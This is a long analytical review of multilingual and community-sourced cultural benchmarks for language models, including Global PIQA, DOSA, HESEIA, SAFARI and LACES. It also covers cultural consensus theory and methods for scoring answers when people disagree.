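The columns are hard to compare because the translated questions have four options and the native ones have two. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g, so

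k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Lingala scores drop by 20 points from the translated questions to the native ones, which the contributors read as a sign that models understand the language better than the culture. After allowing for guesses, the scores are 89% and 44%, which more than doubles the drop. The contributors also caution that the native sets vary in difficulty, so a hard set of Lingala questions could account for some of the drop. The best model's raw score of 59% in Burushaski has a margin of error of nearly 10 points because the set has only 100 questions, so the model may have been guessing throughout.

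The contributors took part in exchange for co-authorship, which gave them a reason to write good questions. But they are mainly language-technology researchers, so they are more educated and more comfortable with computers than most speakers of their languages. *Global PIQA* describes its examples as snapshots specific to these people and not necessarily representative of whole cultures. Reading questions to grandparents brings in another generation, but usually from the same region, religion and class.

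The organisers also influenced which questions counted as cultural. They read the questions in English translation and marked those with words that don't translate well, those about holidays, folklore or sayings, and those whose answers probably vary by region. They then filled each language's 100 places with marked questions first, and these make up 59.9% of the final set. This favours customs that look distinctive to outsiders over habits shared with neighbouring peoples. Each question also had to have one unambiguously correct solution, which discourages questions about customs on which speakers differ.

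### Why more languages don't add diversity within a culture

All three benchmarks report scores by language, but many cultures can share a language. INCLUDE-2.0 has 14,672 Spanish-language questions from 20 countries. Spain supplies 4,327 of them, while Mexico, with more than twice Spain's population, supplies 1,090 and Nicaragua supplies 20. If the questions are pooled, a high Spanish score is substantial evidence of how well a model does on exams from Spain, but almost no evidence of how well it does on exams from Nicaragua.

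Results can vary within a language too. Asking regional questions in Chinese instead of English raised the models' average accuracy by 3.6 points for mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points for Hong Kong. A single figure for Chinese would hide this difference.

A culture can also use several languages. Many Paraguayans speak both Guaraní and Spanish, sometimes in the same conversation. INCLUDE-2.0 has 2,897 Paraguayan questions in Guaraní and 214 in Spanish, so a ranking by language puts most of Paraguay's questions under Guaraní and groups the rest with those from Spain and Mexico. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the country or region as the proxy instead and has annotators write in its dominant language. This separates Mexico from Spain but leaves out people who live their daily lives in a minority language.

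The proxy also determines the weights in an overall score. INCLUDE-2.0 averages over languages, so each of its 91 languages counts for 1/91. Nigeria has 13 of them, which together make up about a seventh of the score, while the 20 Spanish-speaking countries share about 1.1%. Averaging over countries would nearly reverse this. Both methods are valid, but a developer trying to raise the score would prioritize different work under each.

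Adding languages brings more groups into a benchmark, which matters a great deal for speakers of Ekpeye or Burushaski. But it doesn't change how well the benchmark represents the people within each group. If the answer key leaves out the customs of 30% of each language's speakers, it leaves out the same share whether the benchmark covers ten languages or a thousand.

Covering more languages with the same number of contributors can reduce the diversity of contributors within each language. Global PIQA has 350 contributors, an average of between two and three per language variety. If a minority makes up 15% of a language's speakers, three speakers chosen at random would include none of its members 61% of the time, compared with 44% for a panel of five like INDICA's. A hundred speakers would almost certainly include several.

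*Global PIQA* warns that including more languages is not necessarily better. Its contributors want researchers to work with communities to decide whether and how to include their languages.

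## Community-curated alternatives: DOSA, HESEIA and SAFARI

Global PIQA's volunteers were mostly language-technology researchers. Three other projects let people outside the field decide what to include: survey respondents and students in India, secondary-school teachers and their pupils in Argentina, and telephone respondents in four African countries.

### A guessing game about things from home

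For *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) collected "social artifacts", meaning foods, objects, places, rituals and other things that people from an Indian state consider important and expect each other to know. They began with a survey, for which Karya, a company that offers digital work to Indians on low incomes, recruited five people per state. Each person listed five artifacts. After rejecting copied answers and merging different spellings of the same artifact, the researchers had 267 artifacts from 18 states.

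Six new recruits from each state then played a version of the game Taboo in pairs. One player described an artifact from the survey in up to five simple sentences, without using synonyms for it. The other had two guesses and couldn't ask questions. The clues had to be ones that most people from the state would know or agree with. Three players described each artifact, and their clues were mostly alike. Afterwards the researchers asked each pair which artifacts were missing from the list and how they would describe them. This added 348 artifacts, for a total of 615.

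One artifact from Maharashtra is *tandalachi bhakri*, which the players described as white, made of rice and eaten instead of roti. SANSKRITI's annotators, who worked from Wikipedia and a travel site, would have had little reason to write a question about plain bread.

Seth and colleagues gave four models the players' clues and the name of the state, and allowed two guesses. Their figures for each state imply that GPT-4 identified 57% of the survey's artifacts but only 28% of those added after the game. For Google's PaLM 2, the shares were 51% and 14%. The players had said that many of the survey's artifacts were popular all over India, and one said the game brought to mind things that are "very implicit to us". People asked once for something typical may well start with what outsiders already know.

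The drop has other causes too. Assam supplied 56 of the 348 additions but only 11 of the 267 survey artifacts, and GPT-4 did badly on Assam. If the additions had the survey's mix of states, GPT-4 would score about 35% on them, still about 23 points below its score on the survey artifacts. The clues for the additions may also be worse, since they came from conversation, while three pairs had tried out the clues for each survey artifact. Seth and colleagues don't report how often the human players guessed correctly, so the quality of the clues is hard to judge.

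When the models were wrong, they often named something more famous. Given clues about Teej, a festival in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan at which women fast for their husbands' long lives, they answered Karwa Chauth, a similar Punjabi festival that Bollywood films have made familiar. All four models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Stereotypes that pupils and teachers know

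The other two projects, HESEIA and SAFARI, collected stereotypes rather than customs. AlKhamissi and colleagues call this "culture as bias". A model does well on such a test if it knows a stereotype and refuses to endorse it.

Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) collected the data for *HESEIA* through a free course on AI that a university in Córdoba, Argentina, ran for 370 secondary-school teachers. The 245 teachers who finished it taught a lesson on stereotypes to 5,370 pupils aged 13 to 19.

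The teachers learned to write minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one attribute, such as "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and the same sentence with "poor". Each wrote at least two on a worksheet, answered them, folded the paper to hide the answers and passed it on. When it came back with at least four sets of answers, the writer could see which colleagues shared the stereotype. Teachers could then enter sentences in EDIA, a program that shows which version a language model gives a higher probability. Their pupils wrote more sentences in class, on the subject of the lesson, and the teachers checked them for personal details and offensive content. The resulting dataset has 45,416 sentences in Spanish.

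In a music lesson, pupils wrote that the *cuarteto cordobés*, a popular dance music from Córdoba, is for uneducated people. A dataset designer in California would be unlikely to think of it as a mark of class.

Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues asked four models whether each sentence expressed a stereotype, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. When a model recognised a stereotype, they asked separately whether it agreed with it. The comparison below is with the Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, a crowdsourced dataset originally in English and centred on the United States.

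| | "Don't know", HESEIA | "Don't know", CrowS-Pairs | Recognised but not rejected, HESEIA | Recognised but not rejected, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.8% | 32.9% | 44.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 22.0% | 57.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 45.1% | 22.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.3% | 15.6% | 96.7% | 92.8% |

All four models did worse on HESEIA. Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues take this as a sign that its stereotypes are less familiar to the models, which is probably part of the explanation. But a minimal pair usually contains a sentence that reverses the stereotype or expresses none, and HESEIA doesn't mark which sentence is which. One entry reads, "If you are rich and from Brazil you should be a lawyer." Being unsure whether this is a stereotype is a reasonable response, but the table counts it as a failure.

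### Telephone interviews in four countries

*SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) used telephone interviews rather than a written survey because many people in sub-Saharan Africa speak languages they seldom write, and standard keyboards lack some of the characters. Two local organisations, Mantaray and RAIN Africa, recruited 410 people, with at least 100 each in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Quotas kept the sample close to each country's mix of major ethnic groups, and the participants came from 56 groups in all.

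In calls of up to 15 minutes, interviewers asked each participant, in their preferred language, for 10 to 15 stereotypes common in their society, with no more than three about any one group. Participants rated how offensive each stereotype was and could also rate how common it was. The calls produced 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 other languages.

Most of the material in those 15 languages, however, was translated from English. Except in Swahili, the interviewers took notes in English, because many of them spoke the participant's language better than they wrote it, and linguists translated the notes back. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English, so the translations may be milder than what participants said.

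One SAFARI entry is "Mijikenda people are lazy", about a group of peoples on the Kenyan coast. The participant called it slightly offensive and commonly used. A designer who thinks of Kenyans as a single group would not have asked about it. SAFARI has 1,919 entries about ethnic groups within the four countries it covers. StereoSet, an older benchmark, covers seven African nationalities, and its stereotypes about them came from people in the United States.

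To test models, Verma and colleagues paired a sentence mentioning the trait with one mentioning the group, and asked whether one followed from the other. It doesn't, so a model that says it does has endorsed the stereotype. These are the rates for three of the six models, all from late 2025:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, in English / Swahili | 36.2% / 38.8% | 22.0% / 17.0% | 28.5% / 26.9% |
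| Ghana, in English / Akan | 21.4% / 34.4% | 9.3% / 19.5% | 14.1% / 29.5% |
| Nigeria, in English / Hausa | 18.7% / 30.7% | 7.8% / 16.8% | 15.8% / 30.2% |
| South Africa, in English / Zulu | 16.0% / 18.6% | 4.5% / 4.2% | 12.1% / 17.8% |

In Verma and colleagues' results, models stereotyped more in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons across six models and four countries. The paper says that models stereotyped more in English in many cases, but this happened in only 7 comparisons, five of them Kenyan. Claude Opus 4.5's rate in Akan was twice its rate in English. A safety test run only in English would miss much of this. Some of the extra endorsements could be misunderstandings, though, because a model with poor Akan may say that one sentence follows from another when no stereotype is involved. Verma and colleagues don't report rates for neutral sentence pairs, which would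 show how often this happens.

### Do communities really ask different questions?

Bagheri Nezhad concludes from HESEIA and SAFARI that designing a dataset with a community changes which stereotypes and harms the dataset contains. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) test this most directly in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*. They built the LACES dataset with 83 people from 15 countries. Each participant saw a nationality paired with an attribute, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could add other associations, which the software showed to later participants.

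They then counted how many attributes in each of six datasets had no close match in the other five, using a language model's numerical representations of meaning to find matches.

| | How it was made | Attributes found nowhere else |
|---|---|---|
| LACES | Community | 29.7% |
| HESEIA | Community | 27.8% |
| SeeGULL | Language models, with human checks | 19.6% |
| BBQ | Researchers, by hand | 15.4% |
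| CrowS-Pairs | Crowdworkers | 14.3% |
| SHADES | Multilingual collaboration | 10.9% |

The published percentages mostly don't match the paper's own counts. Dividing the number of unique attributes by dataset size gives 34% for LACES, 29% for HESEIA and 26% for SeeGULL. The two community datasets still come first, but HESEIA's lead over the model-generated SeeGULL shrinks from eight points to three. Community involvement alone doesn't guarantee new material, since SHADES, which Verma and colleagues also list among the community-centred projects, comes last.

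Some of LACES's novelty may come from its looser question, which let participants enter any association they knew. Food was the most common topic, with 792 entries, while negative traits had 338. One entry links Chile with piscola, a drink of pisco and cola, which is a fact about what people drink there and hardly a prejudice.

Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues asked models which country went with an attribute and counted "Unknown" as the unbiased answer. On a scale where 1 is the most biased, GPT-5.2 scored 0.41 on LACES, 0.12 on SeeGULL and 0.02 on BBQ. But the test used 4,718 items, nearly all of LACES, so a model apparently looks more biased if it knows that piscola is a Chilean drink. This undermines the comparison of scores, and scoring the negative traits separately would give a much better one. I think the evidence so far is good that communities raise different topics, but weak that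 models are more prejudiced about those topics.

Instructions also influence what people contribute. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues suspect that fixed examples lead contributors to give more obvious answers, and that LACES did better because its examples came from other participants. DOSA's survey gave *kolam*, the patterns that Tamil families draw outside their doors, as an example of an artifact. Seth and colleagues rejected surveys that repeated the examples, but kolam is still among the artifacts in the dataset.

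A group that vets the stereotypes about itself may also leave out some that outsiders use. LACES participants rated positive associations with their own country at 4.27 out of 5 for how well known they were, but negative ones at 3.51. For other countries, the ratings were almost the same, at 3.53 and 3.43. The researchers think people may be protecting their group's image. Another possibility is that people hear fewer of the insults that foreigners direct at them, since the question was about what was known in the participant's own region.

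### Extracting culture from Wikidata and a model

Interviewing people is slow, so Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tried to automate most of the work in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. They first searched for items from 29 countries in Wikidata, a free database that links dishes, festivals, landmarks and other things to countries. They then gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the list for one country and topic at a time and asked ten times for 30 items that weren't on it, which produced up to 300 candidates per list.

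People checked only the 30% of the model's items that were least popular in web searches, where errors seemed most likely. Three local annotators looked at each, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. This rule is nearly the opposite of CulturalBench's majority filter. A custom that 30% of annotators recognise has a 66% chance of getting at least one "yes" from three people, but only a 3% chance of getting the four votes out of five that CulturalBench requires. The one-vote rule also lets in more mistakes. If each annotator wrongly accepts an invented custom 10% of the time, 27% of invented customs will get through.

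Stepanyan and colleagues are frank about what the method inherits:

- Wikidata has the same gaps for many non-Western countries as the rest of the web, and most of its content is in English.
- Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of the data, while food and clothing, which vary more by region, are scarce.
- Nobody checked the more popular 70% of the model's items.
- Each country has one language, even India and Nigeria.

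To fill some of the gaps, they asked people in nine of the countries about food, clothing and festivals. The answers added about 200 items per topic that neither Wikidata nor Gemini had supplied, so the automatic steps had missed many items even after ten rounds of asking for more.

The gaps can also distort results. When Stepanyan and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o open questions, such as which dishes to recommend to a chef, American items dominated the answers, and items from Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly appeared. The researchers identified items by matching the answers against their own lists. If the Ghanaian list is short, a model could mention Ghanaian dishes that go uncounted. The American lead is probably real because it is so large, but the ranking of the countries at the bottom is less certain.

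*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) uses a similar method for Latin America, with input from social scientists. Models scored higher on questions about Spanish culture than on those about Latin American culture, and their scores varied among Latin American countries. Because the questions were built from Wikipedia, these results apply only to the parts of each culture that Wikipedia covers.

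### Organising a hundred contributors with points

Collaborations can also grow without automation. SEACrowd, a group of Southeast Asian researchers, ran its first project from November 2023 to June 2024 with 86 co-authors and 23 other contributors. They catalogued 498 datasets and wrote standard code for loading 399, which together covered 980 of the region's more than 1,300 languages.

Anyone could join and contribute as much as they liked. Contributors earned points for each task, with more for harder ones and a large number for releasing a private dataset in a rare language. Twenty points made a contributor a co-author, and point totals, recorded in a shared spreadsheet, determined the order of authors. SEACrowd's *SEA-VL Phase 2*, a later project on images, required 300 points for co-authorship and gave a certificate for 200. A core team, including a treasurer, a secretary and a head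 of funding, runs SEACrowd, which has registered a legal entity in Indonesia.

Setting the points system before the work starts should prevent many disputes over credit. But co-authorship is more likely to attract a doctoral student in Manila than a rice farmer. This did little harm in the first project, which mostly gathered and standardised existing data. It would matter more if SEACrowd used the same system to find out which customs people follow.

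### Who answers for the community

Volunteers are rarely typical. HESEIA's teachers had to be free on Saturdays and get permission from their schools, and Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues suspect that teachers interested in technology were over-represented. Including pupils helps, because they took part as classes rather than as individual volunteers. Although the dataset's title refers to Latin America, most participants came from Córdoba and its surroundings, an area of about 100,000 square kilometres, because the course took place in person.

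In India, the survey required fluent English and 12 years of schooling, and the game's players were recruited through two educational institutions, charities and friends of friends. Seth and colleagues reply that Karya reaches poorer people and that Indian public universities reserve places for disadvantaged castes. Both points are fair, but nobody can check how well recruitment reached disadvantaged people, because the researchers wanted participants to feel comfortable and didn't ask about caste, income or religion.

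Among these projects, SAFARI's quotas address self-selection best, but they have limits. Its 410 people came from 56 ethnic groups, an average of about seven per group, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people in remote areas without a telephone or a reliable connection.

Well-connected locals may also end up speaking for everyone else. Part of LACES came from a workshop at Khipu, a gathering of Latin American AI researchers, and 92% of all participants said they could read and write English. Even a project that a community starts itself has this problem. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform on which the Hula people of Papua New Guinea collect translations into their language. Members of the community's WhatsApp language group translate, and the group's administrators review the work. These roles have some legitimacy because they already existed in the community,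 but a Hula speaker outside the group has no say. Outside researchers who hire five people online also choose who speaks for a culture, and they usually know less than the community does about whom they have left out.

Results are also hard to compare between communities, as with any benchmark whose questions differ by country. In English, Gemini 3 Pro endorsed more than twice as many of the Kenyan stereotypes as of the South African ones. But the Kenyan participants may have named better-known stereotypes, even though SAFARI used the same interview and limits everywhere.

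### Cost, pay and control

HESEIA's course cost $300 per teacher, or $111,000 for all 370, which comes to about $2.40 per sentence. That overstates the price of the data, because teachers got 36 hours of training and spent at most two hours writing sentences. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 300 hours on LACES and 8,535 on HESEIA, so LACES collected about 5.5 unique attributes per hour, compared with 1.5 for HESEIA. LACES didn't train any teachers, so which project was better value depends on whether HESEIA's course counts as a cost or a benefit.

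Payment varied widely. SAFARI's participants received more than the local minimum wage and knew the amount in advance. DOSA gave each player a 500-rupee voucher for a game of 60 to 90 minutes. HESEIA paid nothing, but its course was free and officially accredited. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a more conventional dataset of Southeast Asian culture, paid its annotators 17 dollars an hour, and most of them were university students. Payment brings in people who can't afford to volunteer, but it doesn't by itself make the group more varied.

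The Hula set up their own prize fund for the villagers who translate the most. Members who live in cities, who tend to have more money and fewer chances to use the language, pay into it. The fund moves money to the people with the knowledge, but it also rewards speed, which may make the translations worse.

Crediting contributors can conflict with protecting them. SAFARI's participants repeated insults about their neighbours, so Verma and colleagues kept the participants anonymous, which meant they couldn't be listed as authors. Two of the six authors come from the partner organisations, and the acknowledgements name the interviewers and linguists.

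HESEIA had the most thorough consent process of the three. The teachers helped write the consent form for their pupils, heard it read aloud and discussed it. A class could do the exercise on paper and contribute no data, and schools that used EDIA could view and delete what they had entered.

Once a dataset is public, that control mostly ends. LACES's licence lets anyone reuse it, including companies. SAFARI's terms limit its use to evaluating and improving models, but a developer who tries to improve a model by training it on these stereotypes will also raise its score on them. None of these projects describes a way for participants to object to a later use. Tuguesice-PT's builders keep more control by asking people to justify each request for the data, but the university team decides who gets access, not the nine students who wrote the questions.

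## Scoring against a range of answers: cultural consensus theory and subgroup samples

A community that writes its own benchmark still has to decide what counts as correct when its members disagree. Anthropologists have a similar problem in fieldwork, where they ask local people (informants) about customs without knowing the right answers or which informants know them.

In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the culturally correct answers and each informant's knowledge from the informants' answers alone. They wrote soon after Derek Freeman had disputed Margaret Mead's account of Samoa, and they wanted a more objective basis for ethnographers' conclusions. Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that people who know a subject agree more than people who are guessing. Tennis players, for example, give more similar answers to questions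 about tennis than non-players do.

### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

Cultural consensus theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to the whole group, that informants answer independently, and that a given informant has the same probability of knowing the answer to each question. That probability is the informant's competence, D. On a question with L options, an informant who doesn't know the answer picks one at random, so the chance of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)/L.

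Two informants, i and j, give the same answer if both know it, or if guessing happens to bring them together. Adding up the possibilities gives the expected match rate M:

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

which rearranges to

(L × M − 1)/(L − 1) = Dᵢ × Dⱼ

The left side is the match rate corrected for guessing. It is 0 when two people match only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always match. It can be calculated without knowing the right answers. One pair of informants gives one equation with two unknowns, but three informants give three equations with three unknowns, enough to solve for each person's competence.

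Romney and colleagues tried the method on students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Three of them matched as follows (here L = 2, so the corrected rate is 2M − 1):

| Pair | Same answer | Match rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27 of 40 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 25 of 40 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| B and C | 34 of 40 | 0.850 | 0.70 |

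To find A's competence, multiply A's two corrected rates, divide by the rate for the other pair, and take the square root:

D(A) = √(0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70) ≈ 0.35

The same steps give 0.99 for B and 0.71 for C. This test had known answers, so we can check the estimates against the students' real scores, which were 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80 for A, B and C after correcting for guessing. Three people were enough to identify A as the weakest, but not to estimate B and C accurately. Romney and colleagues used all 41 students and estimated 0.33, 0.78 and 0.74 for these three.

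The competences then determine how much each informant's vote counts towards the answer key. On a true-or-false question, the vote of an informant with competence D has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]. One informant with a competence of 0.8 therefore outweighs five with a competence of 0.2, whereas CulturalBench counts every annotator equally. The students' weighted votes gave the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. They gave the wrong answer to the other because most students thought the actor who played Spartacus was called Burton, and a method based on agreement can't detect a mistake that most people share.

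### Testing for one shared set of answers

If a group has two customs, the same calculation scores people who follow the less common one as less knowledgeable and gives their answers less weight. So it matters whether a single answer key fits the group.

To check whether there is one shared answer key, Romney and colleagues put the corrected match rates in a grid with a row and a column for each person. If there is, every entry is the product of two people's competences, so one number per person explains the whole grid. An eigenvalue analysis splits the grid into patterns that each need only one number per person, and gives the size of each pattern, its eigenvalue. The data pass if the largest eigenvalue is several times the next and everyone has a positive value in the largest pattern. For the students, the two largest eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

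Weller had also asked people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. The first pattern explained 69% of the variation among 24 informants on which diseases are contagious, and the second explained 8%. The two patterns explained 23% and 20% of the variation among 23 informants on which diseases need "hot" remedies and which need "cold" ones, and 11 people had negative values. The informants as a group didn't share a hot–cold system, although many writers had treated it as a shared belief in Latin America. A simple majority vote would have hidden this disagreement. Because 23 voters can't tie, every disease would have received a label, including cancer, on which the vote was 12 to 11.

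The test applies to a whole set of questions, though, so a set can pass even when people disagree about some of the customs in it. Suppose 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, everyone knows their own group's customs perfectly, and the groups' customs differ on 10% of the true-or-false questions. The largest eigenvalue is then more than nine times the second, so the set passes easily, and the answer key contains the majority's custom for every disputed question. If the groups differed on 30% of the questions, the ratio would fall to about 2.6 and the data would probably fail.

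Romney and colleagues advise against relying much on the inferred answer to any particular question. Some later versions of the theory allow more than one answer key within a group, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on one of these versions.

### Comparing how far models agree with how far people agree

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor use cultural consensus theory to ask whether models' answers are more uniform than people's. They used 146 World Values Survey questions on 12 subjects, with data from ten countries. Five of the countries (Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany) have little ethnic diversity, and the other five (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru) have much more. The chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups is about 1% in Japan and 66% in Peru.

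Pothugunta and Lalor asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families, how someone from each country would answer. Each model received six wordings of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. The formal version of consensus theory handles only categorical answers, as Weller's *Cultural consensus theory* (2007) explains. Many of the survey's answers are points on a scale, and they used correlations between respondents instead of corrected match rates.

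They then compared how much of the variation the first pattern explained among models and among people. A positive figure in the table means the models' answers were more uniform than the people's. The table also shows how often the two groups' consensus answers matched.

| | Same consensus answer, diverse countries | Extra uniformity, diverse countries | Same consensus answer, less diverse countries | Extra uniformity, less diverse countries |
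|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | +16.7 points | 80% | +17.6 points |
| Corruption | 80% | +22.8 | 88% | +12.1 |
| Science and technology | 36% | +20.2 | 48% | +15.0 |
| Economic values | 28% | +13.9 | 32% | +8.2 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34% | −10.1 | 50% | −21.6 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | −3.1 | 36% | −30.5 |

Models were more uniform than people on 10 of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and 8 of the 12 in the less diverse ones. The average difference across all subjects was about nine points in the diverse countries but only one point in the others, so the tendency does not hold strongly everywhere.

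On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly reflected the people's consensus in exaggerated form. The results on science and technology are more worrying, because someone who compared several models would find that they agree, but often on an answer that the country's people don't give.

Some of the extra uniformity comes from the prompts. All six are about "someone" from a country or a citizen of it, with no age, region or religion given, which encourages a typical answer, whereas survey respondents answer for themselves. The models are also out of date, but larger ones generally gave more uniform answers than smaller ones, so there is no reason to assume that progress alone will remove the problem.

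A more fundamental problem is that the theory doesn't suit some of this survey's questions. Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs and said that personal preferences would need other models. The well-being questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a cash income. A Peruvian who has gone hungry is no less competent in Peruvian culture than one who hasn't. For questions like these, the figures can still show how similar the answers are, but they don't measure cultural knowledge.

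### What people value and what they think others value

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduces Re3Culture, a dataset that makes a fairer comparison possible because it contains people's backgrounds along with their answers. It has 924 participants: 342 from Singapore, 210 from China, and 186 each from Japan and South Korea. Jing Yao and colleagues screened them for ties to the culture, such as language and length of residence. They also sought a mix of ages and genders, of regions in the three larger countries, and of ethnic groups in Singapore.

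Prolific had only dozens of people in China and Singapore, so local firms did the recruiting. Participants had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably left out many older and rural people.

Each participant filled in questionnaires on values such as security, tradition and self-direction, and then answered questions about concrete situations. In both parts, they gave their own values and those they thought their community expected. When considering whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight, one Singaporean ranked modesty first for the community but left it out of their own ranking, which put rewarding competence first.

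Most cultural benchmarks don't separate what people do from what they believe is usual, although the choice between them affects which questions pass a majority filter like CulturalBench's. If 60% of households follow a custom but 90% of people believe it is usual, a near-unanimous vote can accurately record what people think is normal but overstate how many follow the custom. Yao and colleagues add that beliefs about a community may repeat stereotypes or lag behind changes in what its members value.

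### Which subgroups a model resembles

Yao and colleagues used questionnaire answers on a scale from 0 to 5 to score groups on ten values, then averaged the differences between the groups' scores. Subgroups within a culture, such as age groups, differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the four cultures did (0.354). A sample restricted to one subgroup could therefore misrepresent a culture almost as badly as a sample from a neighbouring country.

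They also told models to answer as members of each culture. They tested recent GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models and some built for particular Asian countries. In nearly every culture, the models' answers were closer to what people thought their community valued than to what those people valued themselves. The models also resembled people aged 18 to 44 more than older people. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. Even when the prompt described an individual's background, the models' answers varied less between profiles than real people's answers did between subgroups.

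Chance could explain part of every result except the one about community values. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean scores of two random groups of 30 people will differ by about 0.16 on average, even if their populations are identical. This noise makes human subgroups look more varied and small groups look further from any model. The study compares subgroups with random samples, but those samples contain at least 20% of a culture's participants, and some subgroups may be smaller. Random samples of the same size as each subgroup would be a better check.

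A model that matched every subgroup's questionnaire answers might still give advice that people in those subgroups wouldn't. Participants' questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity had a larger share of the total emphasis than self-direction on law and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but a much smaller share on personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). The mix of topics would therefore affect any overall score, as with the holiday questions in BLEnD.

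The dataset was designed to favour cultural differences, so situations that the four cultures handle alike had little chance of being included. The builders kept only questions that drew different kinds of answer from models playing different cultures, and participants then answered only the questions they rated as culturally distinctive.

### Three ways to score a 60/40 split

Imagine an item that asks what hosts in some country serve an afternoon guest, where 60% of households serve tea and 40% serve coffee. A benchmark could accept only the majority's answer, accept any answer that somebody in the group gave, or compare the whole range of a model's answers with the people's. For the last method, write p(a) for the share of people who give answer a, and q(a) for the share of the model's replies that do. A simple score is

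score = 1 − ½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, summed over all answers a

The subtracted part is called the total variation distance. Four models would score as follows:

| Model's replies over many attempts | Majority answer | Any attested answer | Match to the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tea | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Always coffee | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Tea 60%, coffee 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Tea 30%, coffee 20%, lemonade 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

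The majority rule again rewards a model for never mentioning the minority's custom. BLEnD's short-answer key accepts any answer that respondents gave, so it penalises only the invented one, lemonade. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish matching the shares of different views from covering the views that people hold. BLEnD's rule tests neither, since a model that always says coffee gets full marks. To test coverage, a benchmark builder would have to require both drinks in the reply.

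Matching the distribution rewards knowledge of how common each custom is, but most users ask a question only once. A model with a perfect score would answer "coffee" to four in ten of them, without indicating that tea is more common. An answer saying that most hosts serve tea and many serve coffee would be more useful. A builder could test for this by asking the model to estimate the shares and scoring its estimates with the same formula.

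The formula also penalizes every wrong answer equally, so "green tea" would lower the score as much as "lemonade". For open-ended answers, Yao and colleagues use optimal transport, which penalizes differences less when the answers are similar. It would count INDICA's "bangles" and "jewellery" as a near match.

A model can match the whole population perfectly and still make large errors about subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a hypothetical model that reverses two subgroups, and the same can happen with tea and coffee. Suppose a country has two equally large regions, and 90% of households serve tea in the north but only 30% in the south. A model that gives 30% for the north and 90% for the south gets the national figure of 60% right. The distance between the model's answers and the people's is zero for the country and 0.6 for each region.

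### When one answer is right

Scoring against a single answer is appropriate when a law or fact determines the answer, or when the item asks only for the most common custom. If nearly everyone in a group agrees, the majority rule and the distribution score give similar results.

The choice is harder when people disagree because some of them don't know the answer. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist James Boster walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Women knew more of the names than men did. If 60% of people name a plant correctly and the rest guess wrong, a distribution score rewards a model for reproducing the mistakes. Weighting informants by competence makes sense here but not for tea and coffee, where each answer is true of some households.

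A dataset builder needs answers to many questions to distinguish a subgroup with its own customs from people who are guessing. If the people who give a minority answer such as "coffee" also agree with one another on other questions where they differ from the majority, they probably belong to a subgroup. Those who agree with nobody in particular are more likely to be guessing.

### How many people each method needs

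If a population splits exactly 60/40 on a question, a dataset builder needs about 65 randomly chosen annotators for a 95% chance that the majority's answer wins the vote. Accepting every answer that any annotator gives requires fewer people. A sample of five will include at least one person from the 40% about 92% of the time, but someone from a 10% minority only 41% of the time. The builder also still has to remove mistaken answers.

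Estimating the shares to within ten percentage points takes about 92 people, plus another 92 for each subgroup scored separately. Ten subgroups would need about as many participants as Re3Culture has in total. Its questionnaires can support some comparisons of this kind, but no single question about a concrete situation can, because only one to three people from each culture answered it.

Consensus theory needs fewer people, but they must all answer the same series of questions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that consensus models can't work from a single question. Romney and colleagues calculated that nine informants are enough to determine the answers to 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence, if a single answer key exists and average competence is 0.7. INDICA's 25 annotators all answered the same 611 questions,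 so its builders could test whether India, or any of its regions, has one shared answer key.

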